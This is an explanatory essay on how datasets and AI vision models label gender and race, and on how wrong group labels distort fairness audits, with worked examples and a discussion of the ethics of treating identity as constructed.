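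The 2019 audit is still the usual source for how such services treat trans people. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), a paper on misgendering by algorithms, reproduces its accuracy figures instead of newer ones. Those figures describe products from seven years ago, and current systems could do better or worse. However, any system limited to two gender labels will still misclassify non-binary people.

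Some newer tests still use two gender categories. *FaceXBench* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions about faces for models that handle pictures and text, asks "What is the gender of the person in this image?" and offers the answers "Male", "Female", "Both" and "None of the above". The last two are probably left over from questions that show several pictures, where "both images" is a sensible answer. A model that chose "None of the above" for a non-binary person would be marked correct only if the dataset's label allowed it.

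### Men as the default

Vision-language models can describe someone as "a person" instead of choosing between two gender labels. Tests suggest that they do this unevenly.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, converts pictures and short texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. To classify a picture, a researcher writes several descriptions and takes the one with the highest similarity score. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, tried this with 16 gender-related descriptions on FHIBE, a collection of photographs of consenting people who had stated their own pronouns. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description with a probability of 0.69 for people who use "he/him" and 0.38 for people who use "she/her".

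Describing men neutrally is a problem only because women were described that way much less often. Xiang and colleagues see this gap as reinforcing the idea that a person is male unless marked otherwise. The 2019 audit found a similar pattern in image labels. Services often used feminine forms such as "actress" and "starlet", while the only masculine equivalents in the sample were "muscle man" and "male person".

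CLIP's errors were also least common when a person's hair fitted the stereotype for their pronouns. It frequently misgendered people whose hair did not, such as those who use "he/him" and have long hair. BLIP-2, a 2023 model that answers questions about pictures, used the wrong pronouns five times as often for people who use "she/her" as for people who use "he/him".

CLIP and BLIP-2 are older models, so their results don't establish how the leading models of late 2026 would behave. CLIP's behaviour may come partly from its training data. Girrbach and colleagues studied versions of CLIP and of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on the LAION-400M web images. They could predict 60 to 70% of the models' gender bias from how often women and men appeared alongside particular words in that data.

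In a more recent test, *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated images of people at work with their faces hidden or turned away, and had a human check that nothing in the images indicated gender. They showed four freely available models 60 images for each of 15 occupations and asked what the person was doing. Three of the models almost always answered in gender-neutral terms. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes added a gender, usually male.

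They then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The table shows how often each model answered "male" for some of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 26% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
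| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |

The models did not simply follow occupational stereotypes, since they did not label most of the hairdressers as women. When one model was prompted to reason before answering about a florist, its reasoning included the association between flower shops and women, but its answer was "male". No model gave a majority of "female" answers for any occupation dominated by men.

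These numbers are not error rates, because a generated figure without a face has no gender to get wrong. If the image generator tends to draw men when nobody specifies a gender, the images could contain hints that the human checker missed, such as broad shoulders. But both questions used the same images, so the wording alone turned neutral answers into mostly male ones. A developer who asks a model to fill in a form with only two gender options would probably get a similar result.

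Marin-Llobet and colleagues also looked for gender associations inside the vision-language models, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. They checked whether a patch's numbers were closer to those for words like "father" or for words like "mother". For babysitters, the numbers were closer to the female words even though the models' answers were mostly "male". Female associations were strongest in the later middle layers and faded before the output, while male ones kept growing. Changing the colour of a figure's clothes from blue to pink substantially weakened the male association. This measure correlated only moderately (0.52) with a second way of reading gender from the same models, so the findings about what happens inside them are less certain than those about their answers.

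None of these images showed someone who had stated a non-binary or trans identity. The test therefore shows how the models describe gender by default, without information about a person's identity, but not how they would describe someone who had stated such an identity.

### Perceived gender presentation and the third option

Some dataset makers have responded to the criticism by renaming the label. More Inclusive Annotations for People (MIAP), a set of labels for 100,000 images in Google's Open Images collection, records perceived gender presentation. According to *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022), crowdworkers could choose "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown", and the dataset's creators automatically set the label to "unknown" for anyone who looked young.

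Meta's FACET is a test set of about 50,000 people in 32,000 images. In *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) write that nobody can determine gender purely from an image and that trying to do so can harm people who are misgendered. Their annotators instead judged whether a person had more stereotypically male attributes, more stereotypically female ones, or attributes outside the gender binary.

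| Perceived gender presentation in FACET | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More stereotypically male | about 33,000 | 67% |
| More stereotypically female | about 10,000 | 21% |
| Outside the binary | 95 | about 0.2% |
| Unknown | about 6,000 | 11% |

The new name is more accurate because the label records an annotator's impression, but changing the name does not change which label a picture receives. Clarifai was already calling its output "gender appearance" in 2019, and it still classified 79 of the 350 #transwoman photographs as masculine. The company could answer that it was only describing looks, but a customer who wanted to know users' gender would have got the same wrong answers under either name.

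The careful wording also tends to disappear when others use the data. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) takes its Open Images labels from MIAP but, following earlier research, calls them "male" and "female". When Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with MIAP, they left out everyone whose gender label was "unknown". Both papers explain these choices, and neither is unusual. But the "unknown" label covers children, people who appear too small or hidden to judge, and people whose presentation is ambiguous, so dropping it excludes all of these people.

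A third option for non-binary people has a different weakness, which is that non-binary people don't look any particular way. An annotator who saw Robin, the invented non-binary person with short hair and a suit, might well choose "more stereotypically male" even with a third option. Another annotator might choose the third option for a man in a dress. FACET's 95 people are therefore the ones annotators saw as neither masculine nor feminine, and nobody knows how many of them are non-binary or how many non-binary people are among the other 50,000.

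Models use the option even less. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that the model InternVL2-8B, which could choose "nonbinary", gave that label to 332 of 5,675,715 people in AI-generated images, or about one in 17,000. The researchers also checked a sample of the images in which the model had found no recognisable gender, to see whether they included non-binary people. They found mostly blurred, distant or covered figures, along with body parts, infants and non-human creatures.

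Such small groups are of little use for disaggregated evaluation. Gustafson and colleagues tested a program that traces the outline of each person in a picture. Its average score was 72.2 for people with more stereotypically male attributes, 70.8 for those with more stereotypically female ones and 63.0 for those outside the binary. The last score covers only people with a checked outline in FACET, at most 95, so it is weak evidence of a serious failure. FACET also sorts people into 52 occupations and activities, and comparing groups within each would leave fewer than two people outside the binary per category on average.

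Asking people directly does not solve this by itself. In Casual Conversations, a video dataset of about 3,000 paid participants who reported their own gender, two chose "other" and 62 did not answer. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* reports a separate error rate of 4.9% for the two who chose "other", but the rate could easily have been very different with two other people. Scheuerman and colleagues had 1,050 photographs from the three non-binary hashtags because they searched for them deliberately. A third option becomes useful for evaluation when researchers recruit enough people who would choose it.

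### Predicting a gender label from colour

A program can match most of a dataset's gender labels without recognising anything that people would call gender. Meister and colleagues searched two large collections of everyday photographs, Open Images and COCO, for what they call gender artifacts, visual cues correlated with a dataset's gender labels. For COCO, they derived the labels from words in the captions.

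In one test, Meister and colleagues reduced each photograph to its average amounts of red, green and blue, then trained a simple classifier to predict the gender label from those three numbers. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen "female" picture a higher female score than a randomly chosen "male" one, so guessing yields 50%. The classifier reached 58.0% on COCO and 59.1% on Open Images. The researchers think it did better than guessing because many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while many of the women were light-skinned and photographed close up.

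They went on to train classifiers on other reduced versions of the COCO pictures.

| What the classifier had | AUC on COCO |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person, with the background blacked out | 92.7% |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| The position of the person's joints and facial features | 64.8% |
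| The size and position of a box around the person | 58.0% |
| The average colour | 58.0% |

Skateboards, ties and snowboards were associated with the label "male", and hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears with "female". Some of these patterns carried over between datasets. A gender classifier trained on COCO images with the people covered up scored 60.7% on Open Images.

The AUC of 58% for colour is only a little better than guessing, and it doesn't show that a classifier that sees the whole picture relies on colour. Blacking out the background hardly lowered performance, so the person alone provides nearly all the information a classifier needs. Meister and colleagues make no claim about which cues cause any particular prediction.

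The experiment does show that agreement with the labels is poor evidence that a program measures gender. A classifier's answer might amount to what Meister and colleagues call "the gender expression of the person most likely to be holding an umbrella". Such a classifier would score well on pictures that follow the same pattern but misclassify a woman on a skateboard. This is a problem of construct validity, and it affects appearance labels as well as identity labels, since grass in a picture is not part of how masculine someone looks.

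Developers cannot make a model ignore gender by hiding the people in pictures. Meister and colleagues examined a method that learns to erase gender cues and found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background, which a program may need to recognise objects. They recommend leaving the cues in and checking a model's results separately for each gender. This requires gender labels, and they acknowledge that their own use of "male" and "female" lends legitimacy to the binary. University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) reports that Scheuerman's team would instead like companies to give up gender classification and use specific labels such as "long hair" or "make-up". Such labels would describe a long-haired man correctly, but developers could not use them to check whether a system works worse for women.

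## How wrong group labels distort a fairness measurement

When an annotator puts someone in the wrong group, the system's result for that person counts towards another group's error rate. Sometimes this only shrinks the measured gap between two groups by a predictable amount. In other cases it makes the worse-served group look like the better-served one. Knowing how many labels are wrong is not enough to tell which has happened.

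Calculating the distortion requires a definition of a correct label. Here, a label is correct if it matches the group the person would report for themselves, unless stated otherwise.

### Label errors unrelated to system errors

Suppose a face recognition system makes errors on a share *e*_A of the people in group A and *e*_B of those in group B. Annotators guess everyone's group from photographs. Of the people they label A, a share *p* truly belong to A and the rest belong to B. Of the people they label B, a share *q* truly belong to B and the rest to A. Suppose also that within each true group, the system does equally well on people with right and wrong labels. The error rates an auditor would find are then

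labelled A: *p*·*e*_A + (1 − *p*)·*e*_B

labelled B: *q*·*e*_B + (1 − *q*)·*e*_A

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (*p* + *q* − 1) × (*e*_A − *e*_B).

For example, suppose the true error rates are 20% for A and 5% for B, with *p* = 0.80 and *q* = 0.95. The measured rate for people labelled A is 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 5%, or 17%. For people labelled B, it is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20%, or 5.75%. The auditor finds a gap of 11.25 points, which is the true gap of 15 points multiplied by *p* + *q* − 1, or 0.75.

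This factor is 1 when every label is right and 0 when the labels are unrelated to the groups. It is negative only if people labelled A are less likely to belong to A than people labelled B are. Otherwise, errors of this kind can shrink a gap but cannot exaggerate or reverse it. An auditor who knows *p* and *q* can correct the measured gap by dividing 11.25 by 0.75. This also enlarges the margin of error, for example from 3 points to 4.

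A smaller measured gap is easier to miss. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) studied audits of the programs that decide who sees an online advertisement. They found that auditors who have to infer people's race and ignore the inference errors can fail to detect a real racial skew.

The amount of shrinkage can also differ between groups. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) reports a test in which researchers inferred the gender of about 4,000 Washington transit riders from their first names. The inferred gender matched the riders' own answers 94% of the time overall, but only 87% on average for Black and Asian names. If *p* and *q* were both 0.94, a 10-point gap between women and men would look like 8.8 points. If both were 0.87, it would look like 7.4 points.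 An auditor might conclude that gender made less difference among Black and Asian riders, even though the true gap was the same and their labels were just less accurate.

### Small groups

The value *p* is the share of people with a given label who belong in that group. It is different from the annotators' accuracy, and it depends heavily on how large the group is.

Suppose 10 people in 1,000 belong to a small group. Annotators correctly label all 10, but they also mistakenly add about 20 of the other 990 people (2%) to the group. The labels are right for 98% of the dataset, but the labelled group now has about 30 members, and two-thirds of them don't belong to it. With *p* at about a third and *q* at 1, a true gap of 15 points would be measured as about 5 points.

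Non-binary people and small racial groups such as Pacific Islanders make up a small share of most image datasets. Suppose a group has 10 members in a dataset of 1,000 people, and annotators label all 10 correctly. For at least 90% of the people labelled as members to belong to the group, the annotators could wrongly include only one of the 990 others. Few labelling projects could meet that standard.

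Rules about minimum group size don't solve the problem. In New York City, auditors of automated hiring tools must compare each group's selection rate or score with the highest of any group, but they may leave out any category with less than 2% of the data, as Bogen notes in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (2024). With correct labels, the group above makes up 1% of the data, so an auditor could leave it out. With the annotators' labels it makes up 3%, so the auditor would have to include it, although most of the people given that label belong to another group.

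### When annotators and the system fail on the same people

The formula above assumes that the system does no worse on people with wrong labels. This is often doubtful with photographs, since a face in deep shadow is hard for both an annotator and a program.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and the system makes 200 errors on A and 50 on B. Annotators label 200 members of A as B and label everyone else correctly. The system is also less accurate on those 200 mislabeled people, who account for 120 of the 200 errors on A.

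| | People | System errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, by their own account | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| B, by their own account | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Labelled A | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Labelled B | 1,200 | 170 | 14.2% |

The system is four times as likely to fail on members of A as on members of B, but an auditor using these labels would conclude that it works worse for B, even though nine out of ten labels are correct. If the label errors had been unrelated to the system's errors, only 40 of the system's errors on A would have involved mislabelled people, and the auditor would have found error rates of 20% for A and 7.5% for B.

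Knowing *p* and *q* doesn't help here. They are 1 and 0.83, and dividing the measured gap of −4.2 points by 0.83 gives about −5 points, which is further from the true gap.

This case is extreme because the system fails on 60% of the mislabelled members of A but only 10% of the others. The gap reverses only when more than half of A's errors fall on the mislabelled fifth of its members. Wrong labels can also make the gap look larger than it is. If none of A's errors fell on mislabelled people, the auditor would find error rates of 25% for A and 4.2% for B, which overstates the gap by nearly six percentage points.

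In gender classification, the label also serves as the correct answer, so a wrong label can hide the system's mistake completely. If A is women and B is men, with the same numbers as before, the system classified 120 of the mislabelled women as men. The annotators did too, so these mistakes count as correct answers. The system correctly classified the other 80 as women, but these answers count as errors. The measured error rates are 10% for women and 10.8% for men, so the gap nearly disappears. The overall error rate also falls from 12.5% to 10.5%, although the system has not changed.

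### Evidence from names and addresses

The best evidence on whether label errors are random comes from outside computer vision. American lenders generally may not ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race, but the law also forbids them to discriminate. To check for discrimination, regulators and companies often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a car loan case against Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement.

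Argyle and Barber show in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* that BISG is most likely to misclassify members of minorities as white if they live in wealthy, highly educated and politically active areas. In a study of lending, these people would often be the minority applicants with the best chance of approval.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out in *Fairness Under Unawareness* how wrong group labels affect a measured gap between groups. Their invented example has two neighbourhoods and a bank that approves all high-income applicants and no low-income ones.

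| Neighbourhood | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 applicants, all approved | 30 applicants, all approved |
| Low income | 30 applicants, none approved | 70 applicants, none approved |

The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race might label each applicant as a member of the larger group in their neighbourhood. Everyone labelled *a* then has a loan and nobody labelled *b* does, so the measured gap is 100 points. Both *p* and *q* are 0.7, so if the label errors had been random, the auditor would have measured a gap of only 16 points.

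In their second example, the bank favours group *b* at each income level. It approves 70% of *a* and 80% of *b* in the richer neighbourhood, and 20% of *a* and 30% of *b* in the poorer one. Group *b*'s true overall approval rate is still 10 points lower than *a*'s because more of its members live in the poorer neighbourhood. Assigning race by the same method gives an estimated gap of 46 points.

Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities instead. Each applicant from the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of *a* and 0.3 of a member of *b*. This gives exactly 40 points in the first example and about 18 in the second, which is closer than 46 but still too high. They prove that the weighted estimate is right if approval doesn't depend on race among people with the same proxy, here the same neighbourhood. That can hold when a program makes the decision and the auditor's proxies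 include everything it uses. When people make the decision, whether approval depends on race in this way is part of what the auditor is trying to find out.

They then tested both approaches on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders do record race. They hid the race column, estimated race from the census tract, and compared the resulting gaps between groups with the true ones. Assigning each person to a single group exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black and Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them.

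The exaggeration grew when the probability required to assign a race was raised from 50% to 90%. The share of applicants left unclassified also rose, from 6.5% to 63%. Chen and colleagues don't recommend the lower threshold, because its better result came from two biases that happened to offset each other. According to Bogen, Meta assigns people to a group at a 50% threshold, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's researchers and supervisors use the raw probabilities.

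*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) proposes estimating how many approved and rejected applicants belong to each group, without assigning a race to any individual. An audit needs only these totals, but the estimates still depend on assumptions about how the proxies relate to race.

### Reporting a range

If the data cannot determine the gap, an auditor can calculate every value of the gap that is consistent with the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) presents ways to do this when one dataset contains decisions and proxies for race, another contains the proxies and race, and nothing links the individuals in the two.

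Their reasoning can be applied to the second lending example. In the richer neighbourhood, 73 of the 100 applicants got a loan. Group *a* has 70 members there and group *b* has 30, so group *a* received between 43 and 70 of those loans. In the poorer neighbourhood, it received between 0 and 27 of the 27 loans. In total, group *a* received between 43 and 97 of the 100 loans, so the gap could be anything from −14 to 94 points. That range includes the true value of 10, but also gaps in the opposite direction. In the first example, the neighbourhood fully determines the decision, so the gap can only be 40 points.

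Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as the proxy for race. Every range was wide and included both the true gap and zero. They could not test BISG itself because the public records leave out surnames. Better proxies would narrow the ranges, and extra assumptions can too, for instance that approval rates change only gradually with income. But when the range is wide, they regard any single figure as spurious, including the kind regulators have relied on.

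The same reasoning applies to the 2,000 people in the photograph example. Suppose the auditor knows that 200 of the people labelled B belong to A, but not which ones. Those 200 could account for anywhere from 0 to 170 of the errors in the group labelled B, so the true gap is between −9 and 25 points. To narrow this range, the auditor would need to ask some of the people pictured which group they belong to and compare their answers with the system's results for them, which is usually impossible for scraped photographs.

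*Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) proved a similar result for systems that rank people, such as job applicants. Nobody can recover the true fairness score from the labels without some assumption about how they go wrong. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) addresses incomplete data by combining separate datasets that overlap only partly and calculating fairness for all the populations consistent with them.

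Some statistical tests also allow for label errors. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) audits face datasets using ages and genders predicted by a model. In one collection of celebrity photographs, the model estimated that 73% of the women but only 36% of the men were in their twenties. A difference that large would probably remain after any reasonable allowance for mistakes, but smaller ones may not. Some results changed when the researchers repeated their tests without the allowance.

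### Does the direction survive?

A range that includes zero does not mean that inferred labels usually mislead. Researchers can check whether they do by inferring race for people who have also reported it and comparing the conclusions from the two sets of labels.

Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Imperfect Inferences*, compared inferred demographic labels with the self-reports of Uber users who had agreed to share them for research. Every inference method they tried misclassified a significant number of people, but the methods reliably showed the same direction of racial disparity as the self-reports. The researchers suggest choosing a method to fit the question, such as one based on addresses for disparities that follow geography.

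This is a good reason not to dismiss inferred labels, though it concerns the direction of a gap more than its size. The advice about addresses also has a drawback. In Chen and colleagues' examples, the gap comes out too large because the neighbourhood is linked to both race and loans. And people who volunteer their race to a company may differ from those who don't.

Bogen likewise describes inference as "directionally informative" despite its errors, but cites health research in which observers' race labels differed from people's own answers in up to 66% of cases. Labels that poor could still show which group fares worse if their errors were unrelated to the outcome. This is harder to assume for images because an annotator and a face recognition system look at the same photograph. Their mistakes are more likely to be related than, say, errors in guessing race from a surname and the time someone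 waited for a taxi.

### Training on wrong labels

Developers also use group labels to make systems fairer, typically by penalising a program during training for any gap between groups. If the labels are wrong, the program learns to close a gap between the wrong groups.

In *Noise-tolerant Fair Classification* (2019), Alexandre Lamy and colleagues proposed a simple remedy for random label errors, which is to use the earlier formula to set a stricter limit on the measured gap. With a factor of 0.75, a developer who wants the true gap to stay below 4 points would train until the measured gap is below 3. Serena Wang and colleagues dropped the assumption of random errors in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020). Their method requires the program to be fair for every grouping that is close to the labels, and the developer decides how close. A wider range of groupings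 may make the program less accurate.

*FairSplit* (2026) compared wrong labels with missing ones. It tested a new training method on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Without the method, the rate at which the program gave a positive answer differed by 52.8 points between two groups.

| Share of group labels affected | Gap when the labels are wrong | Gap when the labels are missing |
|---|---|---|
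| 10% | 28.3 | 21.8 |
| 30% | 53.1 | 28.0 |
| 50% | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| 70% | not tested | 46.5 |

The method still removed almost half the gap when 30% of the labels were missing, but none of it when 30% were wrong. When half the labels are wrong, they are no better than a coin toss, so failure is unavoidable. But with 30% wrong and groups of equal size, *p* + *q* − 1 is still 0.4, so the labels contained usable information that this method could not exploit but others might.

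This is a reason for dataset makers to let annotators leave a doubtful label blank instead of forcing them to choose. The case is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers chose at random which labels would be missing. Real annotators would leave blanks mainly for people who don't fit the categories well, and a program trained without those people's labels might continue to treat them badly.

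Research on missing labels can also leave the measurement problem unstudied. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compares several ways of making a program fairer on US census data, with anywhere from none to all of the race and sex labels hidden during training. It keeps the full labels for evaluation, so it shows how missing labels affect the choice of method but not how far they distort the measured gap. It also excludes any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data, which would rule out the group of 10 in the earlier example.

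### What counts as an error

All these methods treat one set of labels as the truth and measure the others against it. So far that set has been people's own answers, but the right choice depends on the question. According to Bogen, Airbnb had an outside partner record the perceived race of some of its users, to see whether hosts turned down guests of some races more often. In that audit, perceived race is the truth. If the auditor used guests' own answers instead, the same arithmetic would apply, but *p* and *q* would describe errors in the self-reports as measures of perceived race.

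People's own answers can also change, as Liebler's comparison of the 2000 and 2010 censuses showed. An auditor who checked one set of photograph labels against both censuses could get two values of *p*, although no annotator had changed a label. A statistician could reasonably call a mistake on the form noise, but if someone's answer changed because they had begun to see themselves differently, neither answer is an error.

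The difficulty is greatest when people dispute the category itself. The Baloch are an example, and Khan and Fu's classifiers agreed less on their faces than on those of any other group. Suppose an audit compares a system's error rates for South Asian and white people. The system makes 90 errors on 900 people whom everyone calls South Asian, 45 errors on 900 whom everyone calls white, and 60 errors on 200 Baloch. If the Baloch count as South Asian, the error rates are 13.6% for South Asian people and 5% for white people, a gap of 8.6 points. If they count as white, the rates are 10% and 9.5%, a gap of half a point.

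Somebody must decide which group the Baloch belong to before a method for noisy labels can treat one of these gaps as true and the other as distorted. Many Baloch would probably choose neither group if the auditor asked them. Both comparisons also hide the system's worst result, a 30% error rate for the Baloch.

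## The ethical case for treating identity as constructed, and the objections

An auditor who counts the Baloch as South Asian, or as white, changes the result of the audit and also describes 200 people in a way that many of them might reject. Critics of fixed labels see a moral problem here as well as a statistical one. Different writers defend different parts of their argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

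1. Racial and gender categories come from particular histories, some of them histories of domination.
2. Using the categories as natural facts reinforces them.
3. Assigning people a wrong identity harms them.
4. People have some authority over how others describe them.
5. Datasets should therefore treat labels as tied to a context, plural and revisable.

A label is tied to a context if it comes with a note of who assigned it, when, and from which list of categories. Labels are plural if one person can have several, such as a self-reported race and a perceived one. They are revisable if they can change when the person or the category does.

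The claims about history, reinforcement and harm are empirical, though deciding what counts as harm takes some moral judgement. The claim about authority is moral, and no experiment could settle it.

### Categories with a history of domination

There is strong historical evidence that race is constructed in the United States. A 1790 law limited naturalisation to any "free white person", and Congress did not remove the last explicit racial restrictions until 1952. According to Hanna and colleagues, 41 colonies and states banned interracial marriage when such bans were most widespread. They also trace racial statistics to scientists such as Francis Galton, a eugenicist who used numbers to argue that Europeans were superior to other races.

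The history of gender categories is less clear-cut. Governments long barred women from voting, but societies everywhere distinguish women from men. Defenders of a sex binary would say this distinction is based on reproduction.

A racial category's bad origin is also only a weak reason to stop using it, though it is a good reason to ask what the category was designed to do. Benthall and Haynes point out that American civil rights laws protect people under the same racial categories that earlier laws used to segregate them. They worry that this entrenches the categories, but it also shows that people can use a category against its original purpose.

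### Whether labels reinforce categories

Reification means treating a category people made as though it were a fact of nature. Some of the best evidence that it affects people comes from schools. In *Learned Inequality* (2017), Brian Donovan randomly assigned American adolescents to biology lessons that did or did not mention racial differences in skeletons and genetic diseases. Students whose lessons mentioned these differences came to see more genetic difference between races and became less interested in socialising across racial lines.

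Those students read about race in genetics lessons. Few people other than developers see the race column in a face dataset, so it probably influences public beliefs indirectly, through products that display the labels or studies that report them.

Hanna and colleagues are more concerned with what researchers believe. Medical researchers who treat race as a natural cause of illness may overlook poor housing or unequal treatment, and recommend policies that don't work. Hanna and colleagues see a similar fault in group fairness, which treats groups as interchangeable. It counts a five-point gap that disadvantages Black people the same as one that disadvantages white people, although the two may have very different causes and consequences.

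The premise is therefore plausible but only partly tested. It also concerns the use of categories *as natural facts*, so a column headed "race as judged by three annotators from a photograph" would be much less open to this objection than one headed "race".

### The harm of a wrong label

*Gender is personal* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) describes an advertising screen at a Norwegian pizzeria that showed salad ads to people it classified as women and meat ads to people it classified as men. Diners discovered this when the software crashed and the screen displayed its code.

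For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), the same researchers interviewed 13 transgender people by phone, usually for more than an hour. Three participants worked in technology, and several identified as non-binary. The researchers asked participants about being misgendered, then described possible uses of automatic gender recognition in marketing, security and robots, choosing examples that were not obviously good or bad. They also asked participants to imagine that the software got their gender right.

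The participants were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that software could recognise something as subjective as gender, and they worried about privacy. Three said that strangers never gendered them correctly. One described wearing longer clothes or leaning forward to hide his chest, and called being misgendered exhausting. Several said they had more control online, where one man chose camera angles that made his jaw look more masculine. Software that assigns a gender from a photograph would take away some of that control.

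The study had only 13 volunteers, recruited mainly through Facebook groups, personal contacts and community centres, so it can show what the harm is like but not how common it is. The participants were also mostly reacting to systems they had been asked to imagine. For the effects of misgendering by people, Hamidi and colleagues cite a national survey in which 41% of transgender respondents had attempted suicide, compared with 56% of those whose colleagues regularly misgendered them. Colleagues who misgender someone may well mistreat them in other ways too, so the survey can't isolate the effect of misgendering.

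Experiments can come closer to isolating the effect of a racial label. In *My Choice, Your Categories* (2009), Sarah Townsend and colleagues gave some mixed-race people a form that allowed only one race and others a form that allowed several. Afterwards, those who had to choose one race had lower self-esteem and less motivation on a task. The study tested the effect of the categories offered, and only in the short term.

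In 2007, Mary Campbell and Lisa Troyer studied people whose race is misclassified by others, using a large survey of young Americans in which interviewers recorded each person's race. American Indians whom the interviewers had recorded as another race were more likely to have considered or attempted suicide. Simon Cheng and Brian Powell questioned the finding in 2011. One difficulty is that a single interviewer's mistake does not itself cause such distress, and is at best a sign that other people often make the same mistake.

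A wrong racial label can also do harm that no one notices. Elizabeth Arias and colleagues compared the race on US death certificates with the race people had reported in earlier surveys. About 40% of those who had identified as American Indian or Alaska Native had a different race on their death certificate. Official death rates for these groups are therefore too low unless statisticians correct them, and a health department that relies on the uncorrected figures could underestimate these groups' needs.

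So the premise holds for people who learn that they have been misclassified and for groups whose problems disappear from the statistics. A woman whose holiday snapshot is mislabeled in a dataset she has never heard of may suffer neither harm, but she could still object that strangers had no authority to classify her.

### Who has authority over a description

Hamidi and colleagues connect misgendering with autonomy, the ability to direct one's life by one's own considerations and not simply by those imposed from outside. On this view, people normally deserve to be believed about their own gender, because nobody else is better placed to know it.

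A person's authority to state their own identity does not extend to the other things a label can record. A man can say with authority that he is Latino, but not that shop guards see him as Latino, because that is a fact about the guards.

People also dispute how far the authority extends to race. In 2015 Rachel Dolezal, who had presented herself as Black, resigned as head of a civil rights organisation's local chapter after her parents said she was white. In 2017 the philosopher Rebecca Tuvel argued in *In Defense of Transracialism* that the reasons for accepting trans people's identities also support accepting a sincere change of race. Many critics rejected the comparison, some because they think being Black depends on ancestry and a shared history that nobody can acquire by choice.

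Sometimes the authority to define an identity belongs to a group rather than to the individual. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe Indigenous tribes that run their own data collection and reject "blood quantum", an outside standard that defines membership by the fraction of a person's ancestry that is Indigenous. A tribe may also exclude someone who identifies as a member.

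Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Someone who accepts them could decide that datasets should have no race or gender labels at all. Someone who thinks that sex is fixed and races are biological could still want every label tied to a context, because an annotator working from a photograph is guessing. The case for recording who made the guess therefore depends on very little of the argument, while the case for letting people change their labels depends on more of it, especially the claim about authority.

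### Do fairness tests need stable groups?

Nobody can show that a system works worse for Black women without first deciding who counts as a Black woman. If every person had a unique and changing description, there would be no groups to compare, which might benefit companies accused of discrimination. Andrus and Villeneuve give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US Centers for Disease Control asked for patients' race but state and local authorities often left it out. The missing data hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until the data improved.

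Defenders of revisable labels can reply that groups have to stay the same only during a comparison. A researcher can collect detailed answers, combine them into a few groups for one audit, and combine them differently for the next. A man who writes "Lebanese" can count as white in a comparison with older American data and as Middle Eastern in a new one.

The answer is weaker for trends over time. If the error rate for white people falls after Middle Eastern people are no longer counted as white, part of the fall may come from the change in membership. A researcher would have to keep calculating error rates for the old groups alongside the new ones, which is possible only if the detailed answers still exist. Choosing new groups for each audit also adds to the risk, raised by Abdu and colleagues, that a company will pick groups that make its results look good, unless it has to name them in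 advance.

Another objection is that self-descriptions can miss discrimination, since a landlord who turns away people who look Black does not ask how they identify. Andrus and Villeneuve give the same warning. This is a sound objection to using *only* self-reports, but plural labels avoid the problem because the dataset can record both that a woman calls herself Latina and that three annotators saw her as Black.

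She might still dislike having the annotators' impression on file. Her wishes would then conflict with the interests of people who face the same treatment. A small test set, assembled with consent for one audit, would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

### Fixed classes in the law

Anti-discrimination law names a fixed list of characteristics, such as race, sex and religion, and regulators often expect results in official categories. A dataset with 40 self-described ethnicities could leave a company unable to show that it obeys the law.

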